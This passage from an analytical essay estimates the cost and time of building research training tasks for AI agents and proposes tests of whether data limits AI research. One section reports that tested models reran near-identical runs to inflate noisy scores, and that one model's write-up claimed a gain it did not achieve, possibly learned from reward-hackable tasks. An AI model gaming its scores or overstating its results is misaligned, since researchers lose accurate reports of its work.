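AI-built tasks also stop being useful as models improve. Lu and colleagues tested frontier models on ten of their cheaper environments, and the models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from it and 74% when they had to design their own. If the pass mark were the paper's result, a company that drops tasks once models pass them 70% of the time would already drop many of these. Tasks stay useful for longer if the grader measures the size of the improvement. Yang and colleagues found that training on repeated successes on easy tasks even made their model worse, so they used at most three trajectories per task.

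### The cost of a usable task

Generating a task can cost much less than getting one worth keeping. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of how well AI agents reason about what others know, reports costs of $0.74 per task generated and $9.70 per task accepted, because the pipeline attempted about 13 tasks for each one it kept.

The table applies the same accounting to 100 research tasks, starting from the $140 build cost calculated for Wang and colleagues. It assumes that 85% of builds succeed, as in that project, and that failed builds cost as much as successful ones. A model then attempts each task 16 times. At the rates used earlier, each attempt costs $7.50 for 500,000 tokens and $2.50 for an assumed GPU-hour. The table also assumes that a third of the tasks have a useful difficulty, as in the work of Cai and colleagues. An engineer spends two hours inspecting each of those, at $100 an hour, and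 rejects 30%, the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI estimated were broken.

| Step | Tasks at the start | Cost per task | Total cost | Tasks left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build and check with AI | 100 | $140 | $14,000 | 85 |
| Measure the difficulty | 85 | $160 | $13,600 | 28 |
| Inspect by hand | 28 | $200 | $5,600 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **$33,200** | **20** |

Each usable AI-built task costs $1,660, about 12 times the price of building one. The engineers' version of the loss-jump task cost $4,000, or $5,700 per usable task if 30% of such tasks are broken. The AI-built task costs less than a third of the higher figure.

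Better task proposals would save more money than cheaper models. Halving the build cost lowers the price of a usable task to $1,310, while doubling the share of tasks with a useful difficulty lowers it to about $980, even though the engineer then has twice as many tasks to inspect.

The $1,660 applies only to research with small experiments and a measurable result. If one attempt needs 1,000 GPUs for a day and costs $60,000, measuring the task's difficulty with 16 attempts costs $960,000, even if an AI model built the task cheaply.

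## Adding up the bill and the time

To estimate the total cost of the data, an analyst works out how many practice tasks a company still has to buy and multiplies by the cost of building each one and training on it:

total cost = kinds of work × practice tasks per kind × (1 − share covered) × (building cost + computing cost)

The share covered is what commercial training already teaches, so this term removes what the company would have bought anyway. The computing cost assumes five uses of each task with 64 attempts per use, or 320 attempts. Each attempt generates $7.50 of text and runs experiments at $2.50 per GPU-hour:

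computing cost = 320 × (GPU-hours per attempt × $2.50 + $7.50)

The table works through three cases. All the inputs are assumptions, though most come from the earlier calculations.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kinds of research work | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Practice tasks per kind, from scratch | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share covered by commercial training | 80% | 50% | 20% |
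| **Tasks to buy** | **2,000** | **30,000** | **720,000** |
| Building cost per sound task | $1,660 | $13,400 | $57,100 |
| GPU-hours per attempt | 0.5 | 64 | 192 |
| Computing cost per task | $2,800 | $53,600 | $156,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$9 million** | **$2.0 billion** | **$153 billion** |

Epoch AI's list has just over sixty kinds of work. In the low case, AI systems can skip some of them, and in the high case, the list is incomplete. The low figure for practice tasks, 250, is close to the 242 that Falck and colleagues used to train their model to replicate research. The high figure, 10,000, is the minimum that a Chinese team told Huxiu it takes to make a model fairly capable in a narrow field. The two figures are far apart partly because the smaller number of tasks produced a measurable improvement, while the larger is meant to produce competence.

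The building costs cover three cases: AI builds the tasks and an engineer inspects them, engineers build them with some help from a frontier researcher, or frontier researchers do all the building. All three costs allow for 30% of tasks being broken. The experiments range from half an hour on one GPU to a day on eight.

In the middle case, computing power costs $1.6 billion of the $2.0 billion total, and building the tasks costs only $400 million. Researchers' logs would lower the total only slightly, because the logs replaced 210 tasks in the earlier example, which is less than 1% of the 30,000.

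The middle case probably sets the price per task too low, because the tasks that commercial training doesn't cover, and that still have to be bought, cost more than average. In the earlier example of debugging, launching and choosing, the remaining tasks cost an average of about $26,000 each, or $37,000 after allowing for broken ones. Using that price instead of $13,400 raises the middle total to $2.7 billion.

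### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, gives these totals:

| Input changed | Total at its low-case value | Total at its high-case value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice tasks per kind | $0.5 billion | $20.1 billion |
| GPU-hours per attempt | $0.5 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Share covered | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Kinds of work | $1.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
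| Building cost | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |

The number of practice tasks per kind of work affects the total most, changing it by a factor of 40. The size of the experiments changes it by a factor of about 10. The cost of building the tasks affects it least, even though prices per task are the best documented of these numbers and get most of the attention. The most useful research for improving the estimate would therefore be on how quickly models improve as the number of research tasks grows.

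The low and high cases are also less likely than they look, because each needs every input to be extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they can be roughly combined by taking the logarithm of each factor by which the total rises, squaring these, adding them up, taking the square root and converting back from the logarithm. From the middle case to the high case, the factors are 10, 2.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.65, which combine to about 14 instead of the 76 that separates the two cases. The same calculation for the low case gives about 9. The range then becomes $0.2 billion to $27 billion, which is still very wide and should probably be wider, since the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For instance, if skills transfer poorly, commercial training will cover less and each kind of work will need more tasks.

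### What companies already spend

The building and computing costs come out of different budgets, so they need separate comparisons. The best-known figure for building comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, as Barber and Denain recount. The middle case's building cost of $400 million is 40% of $1 billion, but the plan was still under discussion and covered every field in which Anthropic trains models. If AI research got a tenth of the $1 billion, the company could build about 7,500 of the 30,000 tasks.

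Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2026. The figure seems to come from a forecast OpenAI made in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025), the company expected training costs of over $9 billion that year and up to $19 billion the next. The $1.6 billion in the middle case is about 8% of $19 billion. The true share may be smaller, because OpenAI's spending plans have grown. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that the company raised its expected cash burn for 2026 from $17 billion to $25 billion, although cash burn also depends on revenue and on costs other than training.

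Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 filing to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, the middle case would take about 14% of a year's spending on those uses. The breakdown has no separate line for data, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between training, research and customers.

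Anthropic could afford the middle case. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But it needs most of that money for other spending, because since the end of 2025 it has committed to spend $417 billion on computing and infrastructure, under agreements lasting up to 20 years.

The revenue of the companies that sell data gives a view of the whole market. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese article on Mercor's finances. Its annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, reached $2 billion in June. Inc. Russia gives annualised figures of over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1.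 Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS, and ChinaTalk mentions $100 million a year for AfterQuery. Together these come to

$2 billion + $1 billion + $0.5 billion + $1 billion + $0.1 billion = $4.6 billion a year

The sum leaves out large sellers such as Scale AI and Turing. It also combines figures from different dates and includes work on testing models. Annualised figures overstate what a growing company has earned, and doubling what Mercor earned in the first half of the year gives only $1.2 billion. Still, the total is consistent with Transformer's statement that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year.

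The companies' internal spending on data may be just as large. Transformer cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of their computing power. That share of OpenAI's $19 billion would be $3.8 billion a year, not counting employees' time.

Chinese companies spend far less, at least with American suppliers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports industry sources' estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this figure covers more than environments and that nobody has published a separate figure for them, though some articles treat the $500 million as spending on environments. Split evenly, it comes to about $83 million per laboratory, which would pay for about 6,200 tasks at the middle case's building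 cost if a laboratory bought nothing else.

### What $1 billion buys, and the case for $100 billion

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI might spend around $30 billion that year and Anthropic around $6 billion. Greenblatt reasoned that if companies like these spent a twentieth of their money on environments, the total could easily be $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. A hundred dollars pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. But engineers often make many similar environments in one batch, so a batch of 100 at that price could still have $10,000 of work behind it.

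The illustration covers only the purchase cost. The next table adds the cost of computing power for five uses of each task, using the middle case's figures of $2,400 for a coding task and $53,600 for a research task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing if they are coding tasks | Computing if they are research tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion | $536 billion |
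| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion | $54 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million | $5.4 billion |

No company could train on 10 million research tasks of this size. So for research, only the most expensive of Greenblatt's three options is realistic, unless the experiments are tiny. This supports Greenblatt's conclusion that companies can afford to spend a lot on each environment.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months to sell datasets, expects a much larger bill. AI companies will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years, Ho predicts in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho argues that language models generalise poorly. Their performance is inconsistent even in programming, where companies have invested heavily, and existing datasets barely represent most of the skills that matter economically.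 Companies would therefore have to collect data for one field after another. Ho's example is complex data analysis in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time.

Ho also argues that this data is hard to make. Most work depends heavily on context that is difficult to reproduce in an environment with a grader, and a recording of one good approach doesn't show whether others would have worked better.

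The $100 billion is less extreme than it sounds. If the five sellers' $4.6 billion a year kept growing by 70% annually, as Mercor's revenue did in the year to mid-2026, their combined sales would pass $100 billion in the sixth year. But Ho's forecast covers data for the whole economy, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI research alone. Ho also sells datasets and benefits if customers believe the forecast.

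Ho's reasons are more useful than the total because an analyst can put them into the formula. If models generalise as poorly as Ho believes, commercial training might cover only 20% of the need, and each kind of work might take 10,000 practice tasks. With the other inputs at their middle values, AI research alone would cost $32 billion. That is roughly OpenAI's total spending in 2025, so a leading company could pay it over several years, but not from its current data budget.

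### What more money can't speed up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer that the "market economy will find a way" past a shortage of data. The spending figures support this for the middle case, but it is hard to tell from a budget whether companies can also buy the data quickly.

A budget can be misleading when few people are qualified to do the work. Mercor pays experts over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. That buys about 36,000 hours of work a day, enough for 900 tasks at 40 hours each. If 30% of tasks are broken, a company has to finish about 42,900 to end up with 30,000 sound ones, which Mercor's experts could apparently do in 48 days. But these experts are doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists of all kinds, and few of them have trained a large model. In the middle case, each task needs six hours from a frontier researcher,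 which comes to 257,000 hours, or nearly 130 researchers working full time for a year. Higher pay moves these researchers between companies but doesn't quickly increase their number.

Ordinary builders are easier to find. Mercor has over 100,000 experts in its network, including 30,000 added in 2025, so it could probably staff a project with 1,000 engineers in weeks. A company hiring on its own would take longer. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. At that rate, a company would have to screen 50,000 to 100,000 people to find 1,000.

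Managing the builders is harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A researcher said that supervisors were hard to find and that it was a struggle to keep contractors motivated and stop them from handing the job to a language model. Buying from several suppliers doesn't remove this work. Contracts often run to seven figures per quarter, so at an assumed $2 million a quarter each, a company spending $1 billion a year would have 125 contracts to oversee.

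Rushing can make the checking worse. A contractor on a project for a leading AI laboratory told bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of workers tripled. This is one person's account, and it comes from communications work, not engineering, but such rules could plausibly produce tasks that nobody had tested properly.

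Doubling the number of builders saves less time if it lowers the quality of their work. If 1,000 builders each finish one task a week, 42,900 tasks take 43 weeks. With 2,000 builders, they should take 21. But if the faster expansion lowers the share of sound tasks from 70% to 50%, the company has to finish 60,000 tasks to get the same number of sound ones. The extra tasks add about $160 million to the building cost, and the work takes 30 weeks, so doubling the workforce saves 13 weeks instead of 21.

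A company has to build a batch of tasks, train a model on it and see what the model learned before it knows what the next batch should contain. Greenblatt thinks better methods of making environments may improve their quality more than higher spending will. However, what a company learns this way may not stay useful, since Greenblatt also expects methods of making data to transfer less well to later models than other advances do.

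### From builders to calendar time

The next table shows roughly how long the middle case would take. The estimate assumes that each task takes one person-week, the 40 hours used earlier, and that 15% of the builders are frontier researchers. It also assumes 26 weeks for steps that adding builders wouldn't shorten: 8 to recruit and train people, 12 to build a trial batch and learn from it, and 6 for the final training run.

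| Builders | Of whom frontier researchers | Weeks of building | Other steps | Total weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 75 | 86 | 26 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 43 | 26 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 21 | 26 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 4 | 26 | 30 |

Having twenty times as many builders makes the project less than four times as fast. The last row is also unrealistic, because its 1,500 frontier researchers outnumber the 1,000 people assumed earlier for OpenAI's whole research staff. A company that assigned 150 to 300 researchers to the project could finish in roughly 11 to 16 months, but it would lose much of the other work those researchers would have done.

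In the high case, the shortage of researchers matters more than the $153 billion cost. Researchers build all the tasks, and the company has to finish about a million. That would take even 1,500 researchers more than 13 years. In practice, the company would have to let engineers or AI models do most of the work and accept tasks that are less useful for training.

Tasks stop being useful as models improve, so a small workforce may never have enough useful tasks at once. With 500 builders, a company gets 350 sound tasks a week. If each stays useful for a year (an assumption), the company never has more than about 18,200 useful tasks at a time, and so can't train a new model on the full 30,000. It would need at least 825 builders to reach that number. Otherwise, it could train on tasks as they arrive and hope that the skill will carry over to later models.

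Finishing the final training run in six weeks is also demanding. One pass through all 30,000 tasks takes 123 million GPU-hours, which would occupy about 122,000 GPUs day and night for the full six weeks. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and says customers already want more than it can supply. It can rent chips at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

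Adding chips doesn't remove the wait for experiments to finish. If the model's weights change only after a batch of attempts has finished, 100 training steps take at least 33 days when each attempt takes 8 hours, and at least 100 days when each takes a day. Companies can save some of this time by overlapping batches, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself. Hiring more people also doesn't shorten the six-month blind solve of a 1,000-hour task.

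Companies that start later can save some of this time by buying environments that others have already tested. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those work. Even when an exclusive contract prevents a supplier from selling the same product twice, its staff remember which mistakes to avoid in the next one. This helps much less with AI research tasks, because the leading companies build many of these in-house and have no reason to sell them.

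## Testing whether data is what holds AI researchers back

Most of the $2.0 billion in the middle case would be wasted if AI agents fail at research for reasons other than a lack of practice. Suppose an agent blames a jump in loss on the learning rate when the cause is a chip returning wrong numbers. The agent may have made this mistake because it had never practised on a faulty chip, had no spare GPU on which to replay the batch, or didn't know that the team had replaced that machine the day before. The model may also be too weak to follow the evidence. More training tasks would directly fix only the lack of practice.

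### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | Where agents should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | On work with few records or practice tasks, even when it is short and clearly described | Training on more tasks of that kind |
| Compute | On work that takes many experiments or long reasoning, with the budget used up | More GPU-hours or more tokens per attempt |
| Context | On work that depends on private code, earlier results or unstated aims | Documents, access, clearer instructions |
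| Ability | On long or difficult work of every kind | A stronger model, with no new research tasks |

A simple check for missing context is whether a skilled engineer who joined the team yesterday would fail for lack of the same fact. If so, the failure is weak evidence about the agent's training.

Data and ability are the hardest explanations to tell apart. A new model usually has both better pretraining and more practice tasks than the one before it, so either could explain an improvement. The most useful evidence comes from cases where only one of the two changed.

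A shortage of compute can also slow a laboratory down without making any agent fail, by limiting how many experiments the whole organisation can run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists compute as a potential constraint that could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The compute explanation in the table covers only whether one agent had enough compute for its own task.

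### Success rates and the supply of data

OpenAI's figures cover real work that researchers handed to agents. The table lists them beside the public data for each kind of work, following the earlier inventory by phase. The rates for single tasks come from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The rates for the three broad categories come from TechRadar and cover August to October 2026.

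| Work | Success without help | Public data | Fits a data shortage? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | A few logbooks | No |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Plentiful text | Yes |
| Communication (category) | 69% | Many papers and reviews | Yes |
| Analysis (category) | 58% | Plentiful papers, patchy records | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure (category) | 43% | Very large for software | No |
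| Launching training runs | 35% | Few records | Yes |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Some published pipelines | Partly |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | Plentiful software, some of it for serving models | No |

Success rates don't closely match the amount of public data, and the match is worst at the two ends. Monitoring has the highest success rate but very little public data. It may be easy because training runs are usually fine. If we assume that something goes wrong in one assignment out of five, an agent that always reports that all is well will be right 80% of the time.

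Agents' results on code are harder to explain by a lack of data. Models have trained on more code than any other kind of work, and companies buy more practice tasks for it, yet agents do worst at writing code for serving models. Missing context could explain this. A laboratory's serving system is private, and engineers fit it closely to the company's own models and chips, so an agent trained on public serving programs still lacks much of the information it needs.

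A shortage of data may well explain agents' failures if the work is divided more finely. Ordinary software is plentiful, for example, but there are few records of anyone tuning a serving system across thousands of chips. However, once agents are known to fail at a task, one can always find some relevant kind of data that is scarce. A fair test would rate the data for each of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list before looking at the success rates. It would also compare tasks of equal length, because agents do worse on longer ones.

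These figures barely cover deciding what to work on, the phase with the least data, because OpenAI's researchers seldom assign high-level planning to agents.

The trend is also hard to interpret. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. Assume that agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve at either. Overall success would still double if the share of easy tasks grew:

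26% × 60% + 74% × 10% ≈ 23%

72% × 60% + 28% × 10% = 46%

Researchers seem unlikely to have changed their habits that much in seven months, so the agents probably did improve. The mix could also have shifted towards harder tasks, in which case the real improvement was larger than the measured improvement.

Comparing real work with benchmarks gives some idea of how much context matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools.

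Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three to four times. Missing context is a natural explanation for the rest, because benchmark tasks include everything needed to solve them and real tasks seldom do. A shortage of data could still be the cause, since most training tasks are also complete and give models little practice at working out what they haven't been told.

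### Knowing the answer in advance

An agent that fails to invent a method may lack the idea or may be unable to carry it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that helps to separate the two. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $7,500 at $2.50 an hour, and had to invent a post-training method for language models that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

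On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower. Adjusting for that and counting only the permitted part of the method lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although its write-up reported one.

Before Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original paper.

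Astra's better score fits the view that Sol lacked knowledge, but Astra is also a stronger model, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI ran a cleaner comparison by giving the text of the paper to Fable 5, the same model as before, which still fell short of the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. More text alone would therefore not be enough. A paper describes a method but gives the model no practice in getting one to work, so the test doesn't show whether practice would have closed the gap.

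More computing power probably wouldn't have helped the agents, Sol and Fable 5. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Because scores vary randomly, this looks like success even when a method has no effect. For example, if such a method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 0.015. With a larger computing budget, the agents could have repeated this for longer.

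The transcripts show that both models knew noise would make the reruns falsely raise their scores. Practice tasks that are open to reward hacking could produce the habit of rerunning anyway. If they did, the problem is the quality of existing tasks, and buying thousands more with equally weak graders would make it worse.

Epoch AI tested only one invention, so the percentages could look quite different for another. The behaviour is more informative than the scores.

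### Judgement with a score and without one

If data is the limit, agents should do worst at research judgement, where the inventory found the least data. *TasteVal*, which tests how efficiently models choose experiments, found nearly the opposite. It separates judgement from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours, within a limit of five days.

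The human baseline was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the test, recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the subject beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and only the best attempt counted. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the experts' best attempts (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

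This is strong evidence against a general shortage of data for research judgement, but AI companies may have already filled the gap privately. *TasteVal* contains a hint of this. Before December 2025, models had to gain 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, to double their efficiency. Since then, they have needed only 4.6. If skill at choosing experiments came only from general ability, this relationship would probably have stayed fairly steady. Training aimed at research could have changed it, although a skill can also improve suddenly once a model passes some threshold. Even if companies did fix a shortage, it no longer holds models back on tasks like these.

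Extra thinking also brought out some skill without any new training. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

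None of the 540 model submissions that *TasteVal* classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't prove that models can't innovate. About 72% of the experts' work combined known parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a known part. A week with one GPU may be too little time and compute for people to invent a new component.

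Research without a score gave a very different result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and access to the open web to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

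The agents did all the engineering without help. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, the expert reviewers found some of the directions the agents initially proposed impressive. But the agents quickly rejected those directions after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

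A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the agents' failure. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. Missing context doesn't explain much of the failure either. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments.

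A lack of data fits the evidence better, since published papers rarely show anyone abandoning a week's work and starting again. Yet the agents also ignored plain instructions about paper length and how often to seek reviews. Following such instructions isn't a research skill, and practice at long office projects might teach it just as well.

Opus 4.8 also took the *TasteVal* test, where it chose experiments towards a known score and was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference that is not statistically significant. Given an open question and a similar number of days, it wrote papers that experts rejected outright. The model and the time available were much the same, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The clearest difference is that the model could see how well it was doing in only one of the tests. Reinforcement learning mostly uses tasks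 with a grader, so models get little practice at judging their own work without one. I expect a shortage of data to matter most for that skill. Efficiency also halved when *TasteVal* hid its scoring method, which is consistent with this.

The evidence from open-ended research is still limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred their own approach. When tested again on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures probably don't come from one model or program.

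OpenAI researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers told the company that they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae. One said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. If a lack of training data were the only thing holding AI researchers back, we would not expect their contributions to appear first in pretraining, because public records of large-scale pretraining are very scarce. However, an agent working with those researchers could learn a lot from the conversation itself.

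### An experiment that would settle it

None of these tests added research data to a model and kept everything else the same. A company could do that by making three copies of one model. It would leave the first unchanged, train the second on 1,000 new research tasks, and train the third on coding and office tasks with the same amount of computing power. Any extra training might help, so the company would compare the second copy with the third to see what the research tasks add.

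All three copies would then attempt new research tasks, written by people who did not build the training set. Only half the tasks should be of kinds the second copy had practised. The company would repeat the test with more GPU-hours, and again with a folder of background documents, to measure how compute and context affect results on the same tasks. Repeating all these tests on a stronger model would show how much general ability can replace practice.

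Suppose the unchanged copy of the model succeeds 30% of the time, the copy trained on coding and office work 33%, and the copy trained on research 42%. Suppose also that background documents add 5 points to each score and extra GPU-hours add 2. Training on research would then add 9 points more than training on coding and office work, a larger gain than from either the documents or the GPU-hours. If both trained copies scored 33%, the company should not spend $2.0 billion on research tasks. If the research copy improved only on the kinds of work it was trained on, the company would need data for nearly every kind.

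Training more copies, on 250 and 500 research tasks, would show how quickly the benefit grows with the number of tasks. That would help estimate how many practice tasks each kind of work needs.

The test set has to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 360 independent tasks for each copy. With 20 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be 15 points, larger than the 10-point effect. Giving every copy the same tasks and repeating each attempt would somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed.

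At the middle case's prices, the main comparison would cost

| Item | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Build and train on 1,000 research tasks | $67 million |
| The same computing power for ordinary tasks | $54 million |
| Build 360 test tasks | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$126 million** |

This assumes that the company already owns the ordinary tasks. The attempts in the basic test add well under $1 million. The total is about 6% of the $2.0 billion bill, a reasonable price for finding out whether to pay the rest. Smaller experiments would be far cheaper, but their results might not apply to large training runs. At the low case's prices, building and training on 1,000 research tasks costs $4.5 million.

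Testing research judgement that can't be scored automatically requires people to supply the answers. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. It has 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. A model's score on 92 comparisons has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so a company would need several times as many to detect a modest gain. To test judgement on whole projects, the company could have original authors review the work, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but each review takes experts days.

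Researchers have already run small versions of the experiment. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to propose ideas on just 10 machine learning tasks. A second agent, which stayed fixed during training, carried out each idea, and the model earned a reward if the result improved. The trained model proposed better ideas than the untrained version and also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together with the earlier experiments on training research agents, this shows that such practice helps small models, but a frontier model may already have learned the same things elsewhere.

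A company that already plans to buy the data can run a cheaper test. It can't build tasks for sixty kinds of work at once, so it could choose thirty at random to build first. After the next training run, it would compare the model's improvement on those thirty with its improvement on the rest. This adds almost no cost, and the model, software and researchers are the same for both groups. However, the test will underestimate the effect of data if training on the first group also improves the model's work on the second, as could happen if practice at launching runs makes it better at monitoring them.

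## Turning the estimate into a forecast of pace

A shortage of data can slow AI research without stopping it, so a forecast has to estimate the size of the slowdown. Until AI matches human researchers, people still do the work that models lack the data to learn, and the slowdown depends on how much other work has to wait for them. After that, AI systems have to generate much of their own data, and the forecast depends on whether each advance still takes less time than the one before.

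### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 12 months, and 20% of that time goes on work that models have no data to learn, such as choosing which experiments to run. AI does the rest ten times faster (all assumptions). People still need 2.4 months for their part, and the other 9.6 months shrink to about one. The project then takes about 3.4 months, which is 3.6 times as fast. If a share u of the time stays at human speed and the rest goes s times faster,

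speed-up = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u) ÷ s)

The speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ u, which is 5 in this case, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

| Share at human speed | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
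| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A data shortage that affects 5% of the work slows research and development only slightly when AI does the rest three times faster, but it matters much more once AI gets very fast at everything else.

The share u is a share of time, so an analyst can't calculate it by counting tasks. Choosing a project may be one task out of sixty and still hold up a team for weeks. The formula also assumes that people move to the work that hasn't been automated. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers choose the experiments and the other 80 carry them out, automating the work of the 80 does not make the 20 faster. To get the full fivefold speed-up, the 80 would have to switch to choosing experiments and be as good at it as the 20.

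AI may also find ways around the missing skill. Forethought expects that AI systems without human help would compensate for such gaps by checking and testing constantly and thinking a great deal. For example, a company could test all 20 ideas at a larger scale instead of relying on a researcher to pick three. This would make up for the shortage of data, but the company would spend more on chips.

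A shortage of data is only one reason some work stays at its old speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on chips for experiments and on larger training runs. In the formula, those figures imply that 56% to 65% of progress still goes at its old speed, mostly for reasons unrelated to data. If we assume that a data shortage holds back 20% of the work and waiting for experiments holds back another 30%, overall progress can be at most 2 times as fast, and ending the data shortage would raise that limit only to 3.3 times.

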